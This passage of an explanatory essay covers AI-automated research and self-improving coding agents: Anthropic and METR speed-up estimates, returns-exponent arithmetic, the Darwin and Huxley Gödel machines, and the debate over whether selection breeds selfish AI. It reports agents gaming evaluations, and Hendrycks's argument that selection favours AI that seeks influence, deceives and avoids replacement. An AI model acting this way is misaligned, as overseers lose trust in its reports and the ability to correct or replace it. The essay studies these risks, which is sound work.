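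The margin is small, though. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a private version of Anthropic's August report, in which the company gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

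OpenAI has published a different measure, perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that, for models tested after their first stage of training, perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, and then fell a long way by GPT-6.2. During the flat years, models became much better at reasoning and programming because of later stages of training, which these results don't cover. An advantage of the measure is that it tests every model on the same text, much as Lenski's group compares its bacteria with a frozen ancestor. But OpenAI used only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement itself may have produced this pattern.

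### How strong is the feedback?

A doubling of pace over one year isn't enough to estimate r, the returns exponent in the growth equation. Anthropic's staff and computing power also changed during that year. Longer records of software research are more useful because they show how much improvement each increase in effort has produced.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If this number is above 1 and AI systems do all the research, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, even with a fixed supply of computer chips. They thought a value above 1 was plausible. A follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.

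To convert these values to the returns exponent, suppose that a system twice as capable does research twice as fast. Then

r = 2 − 1 ÷ λ.

| λ | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 2.8 times as long |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | the same |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.89 times as long |
| 3.6 | 1.7 | 0.61 times as long |

The range therefore runs from a rapid slowdown to an explosion. With the middle value, ten doublings together would take about 6.3 times as long as the first one, so growth would speed up only gradually. The calculation also assumes that AI can do everything human researchers do and that research needs no more experiments than before.

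If that assumption fails, the most likely reason is a shortage of computing power. In an analysis of software progress, Epoch AI notes that some innovations help only in large training runs, so better ideas might not be much use without more chips. It adds that earlier studies probably underestimated software progress, which makes an explosion look more likely. It is unsure which correction matters more.

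METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as it learned more. Taken literally, however, the employees' estimates suggest that something is already holding progress back. A 12-fold rise in effective labour would multiply the pace by only 1.7 if labour counted for about a fifth of the result (12 to the power 0.2 is about 1.6) and slower inputs such as computing power counted for the rest. The other explanation is that employees are far less than 12 times as productive. Both are probably true to some degree. The first counts more strongly against an explosion, because still more labour would help only a little.

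Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen across the industry", and called on companies to slow down. The same month, the writer Ramez Naam took a very different view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), where he interpreted OpenAI's record on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's November figures count against that interpretation, since success rates had at least doubled since March.

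Naam's later argument, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), is stronger. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time on tests with the length they manage in real work at OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from tests gave lengths 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He also finds that the real length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Unlike most research, test tasks come with clear instructions and automatic checks.

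Naam's numbers measure what agents can do reliably without help, while METR heard at Anthropic that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people. An assistant that fails half the time can still save hours if its failures are easy to spot. So AI could be speeding up research now, as Amodei says, and still be a long way from doing it alone, as Naam says. They disagree more about what happens next. If people have to check everything, their time limits how strong the feedback can get, so the length of task that agents complete reliably may be the better number to watch.

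Some forecasters extrapolate Anthropic's index. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. This projection depends on the remaining work being similar to the work AI has already taken over. That seems doubtful, because companies automate the easiest tasks first, and a small share of slow tasks can limit the overall speed of research.

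The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for research that needs no human intervention. No research at Anthropic or OpenAI meets that definition yet. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Smaller experiments have already taken people out of part of the loop. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible for useful software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. It works on coding agents, and what evolves is the program around the language model: the tools, instructions and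 procedures the model uses. The language model itself stays the same. The search has five steps:

1. Start an archive with one simple coding agent.
2. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring so far.
3. Use the records of tasks the parent failed to identify a weakness, and have the parent edit a copy of its own code to fix it.
4. Test the copy on a set of programming problems.
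5. Add the copy to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, and return to step 2.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in published software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had, for example, given themselves more precise ways to edit files and begun to produce several solutions and choose between them.

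The full method did better than two restricted versions, which shows where its gains came from. In one version, a fixed agent made all the changes, so improvements in the offspring couldn't make later changes any better. That comparison is small-scale evidence of the feedback that Yudkowsky had in mind, because an agent that is better at programming is also better at reprogramming itself. The other version kept only the latest program and had no archive, and its weaker results show the value of keeping agents that look unpromising. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so the search could get past points where a population that accepted only improvements would get stuck.

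However, the rules for choosing parents and running tests never changed. People wrote them, and no agent could edit them. In Yudkowsky's terms, the Darwin Gödel Machine merges the object level with one part of the meta level and protects the rest of the meta level from the agents' edits.

The SWE-bench score also needs caution because the problems came from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI said in February 2026 was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its staff had examined 138 of the 500 problems, mostly ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of these, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. In September, Epoch rated the benchmark as flawed. The agents all used the same language model, so familiar problems probably raised early and late scores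 alike and can't easily explain a rise from 20% to 50%. Faulty tests are a bigger worry, because selection would favour any agent whose habits happened to match them.

### Choosing ancestors by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parent agents partly by their own scores. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent's present score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. An agent might score well because of a trick that is hard to build on, while a lower-scoring agent might have cleaner code that its descendants can improve in many ways.

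The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its whole clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agents A and B and their offspring have each attempted 20 problems:

| | The agent itself | Its three offspring | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 solved | 8, 9 and 7 solved | 36 of 80, or 45% |
| B | 9 solved | 12, 13 and 12 solved | 46 of 80, or 58% |

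A search based on present scores would choose A as the next parent, but one based on clades would usually choose B. The program chooses partly at random, so that a clade with few results can still be picked if it might be better than it looks. It can also test agents one problem at a time, instead of testing every new agent in full, and use the computing time saved on promising branches.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested how closely each method's estimate of an agent's promise correlated with the later success of its descendants. On their two sets of tests, the correlations were roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and about 0.6 and 0.8 for their own method. Their best agent solved 56.7% of 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, up from 40% at the start, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their method also used less than half as much computing time as the Darwin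 Gödel Machine.

The saving in time is more convincing than the difference in scores. Scores of 56.7% and 53.3% on 60 problems mean 34 and 32 solved, and a gap of two could easily be luck. A later run with a different language model reached 61.4% on all 500 problems, but on the same flawed benchmark.

Natural selection can't choose ancestors this way, because a change that speeds up later evolution usually has to help its carriers first. The programmers can keep a mediocre agent in the archive indefinitely and return to it once its offspring do well. Barnett's experiment with bacteria came closest to this, because it replaced failed lineages with copies of successful ones.

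Newer programs have gone further. Huxiu describes one, ELITE, that raised an agent's score on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the language model. Another, AIDE², ran unattended for eight days and found seven improvements. In an experiment called Self-Rewriting, a model with 27 billion parameters edited those parameters directly. Its score on unfamiliar mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, and it improved over eight successive rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or made themselves worse.

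Huxiu also cites research on self-improvement in which checking whether a change had helped took between 75% and 94% of the total cost, and simple methods could save about two thirds of the tokens. If these figures are typical, sorting new variants costs more than producing them. The reverse is true in biology, where useful variants are scarce and the environment sorts them for free.

### Breeding or natural selection?

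Both Gödel machines select agents based on the tests that they or their descendants pass. The basic procedure favours agents that are cheap to run, easy for people to understand or careful with other people's files only if a test measures those qualities. Agents selected this way sometimes raise their scores by gaming the evaluation instead of solving the problems.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks selection will have a worse effect on AI in general. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, because they vary, later systems copy features of earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Companies and armies compete, so they will tend to adopt systems that give them an advantage and let those systems make more decisions. Over time, selection would favour systems that are good at gaining influence and avoiding replacement,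 including by deception. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish in the biological sense, meaning that they spread their own kind at the expense of others, which doesn't require selfish feelings.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The selfish machine?* (2024) that selection produces selfishness only in some settings. It does so in nature because organisms that serve their own reproduction leave more offspring, and nobody chooses which ones breed. People choose which AI systems to copy, so AI development is more like breeding domestic animals. Dogs and cattle became tamer because people kept aggressive animals from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accept that selfish AI could evolve if people lost control over which systems get copied.

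They are right that Lewontin's conditions alone aren't enough to predict which traits will spread. But Hendrycks's argument doesn't require AI systems to copy themselves. If a company that uses a ruthless system drives a more careful rival out of business, the ruthless system becomes more common even though people made every decision to copy it. Dog breeders seldom face that kind of pressure. The strength of the comparison with breeding therefore depends on whether people are free to turn down a system that is useful but dangerous.

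A company that trains eight candidate models and releases only the best applies 3 bits of selection. A model can learn far more than that in training. The reinforcement learning run that Thinking Machines analysed could supply up to 320,000 bits. But selection among models adds up if it keeps favouring the same trait. Ten such choices come to 30 bits, equivalent to picking one candidate out of about a billion. If customers and companies want different things each year, most of the selection will cancel out, as it did for the finches.

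Human control over reproduction also doesn't guarantee that people get what they want. Rice farmers weed by hand, and the weeds that survive are often those they mistake for rice. As a result, some barnyard grass has evolved to look more like a rice seedling than like its own wild relatives. The botanist Nikolai Vavilov thought rye began in a similar way, as a weed of wheat fields, although it eventually became a useful crop itself.

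AI systems might come under the same pressure if people choose them by how good their answers look. Suppose reviewers keep the half of many candidate models that they rate higher, and their rating is the sum of a model's real quality and its persuasiveness, which vary equally and independently. This selection raises average quality and average persuasiveness by about 0.56 standard deviations each. If they rated quality alone, the same selection would raise average quality by 0.8 standard deviations and leave persuasiveness unchanged.

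This is a good argument for choosing systems by objective tests wherever possible. A program either runs correctly or it doesn't, and a proof checker rejects an invalid proof however confident the explanation. But people still have to write the tests, as the faults in SWE-bench Verified show, and some of the most important qualities are hard to test. Nobody has an automatic check for whether a research direction is worth pursuing, and OpenAI's researchers still consider their ability to judge this one of their advantages over their agents.
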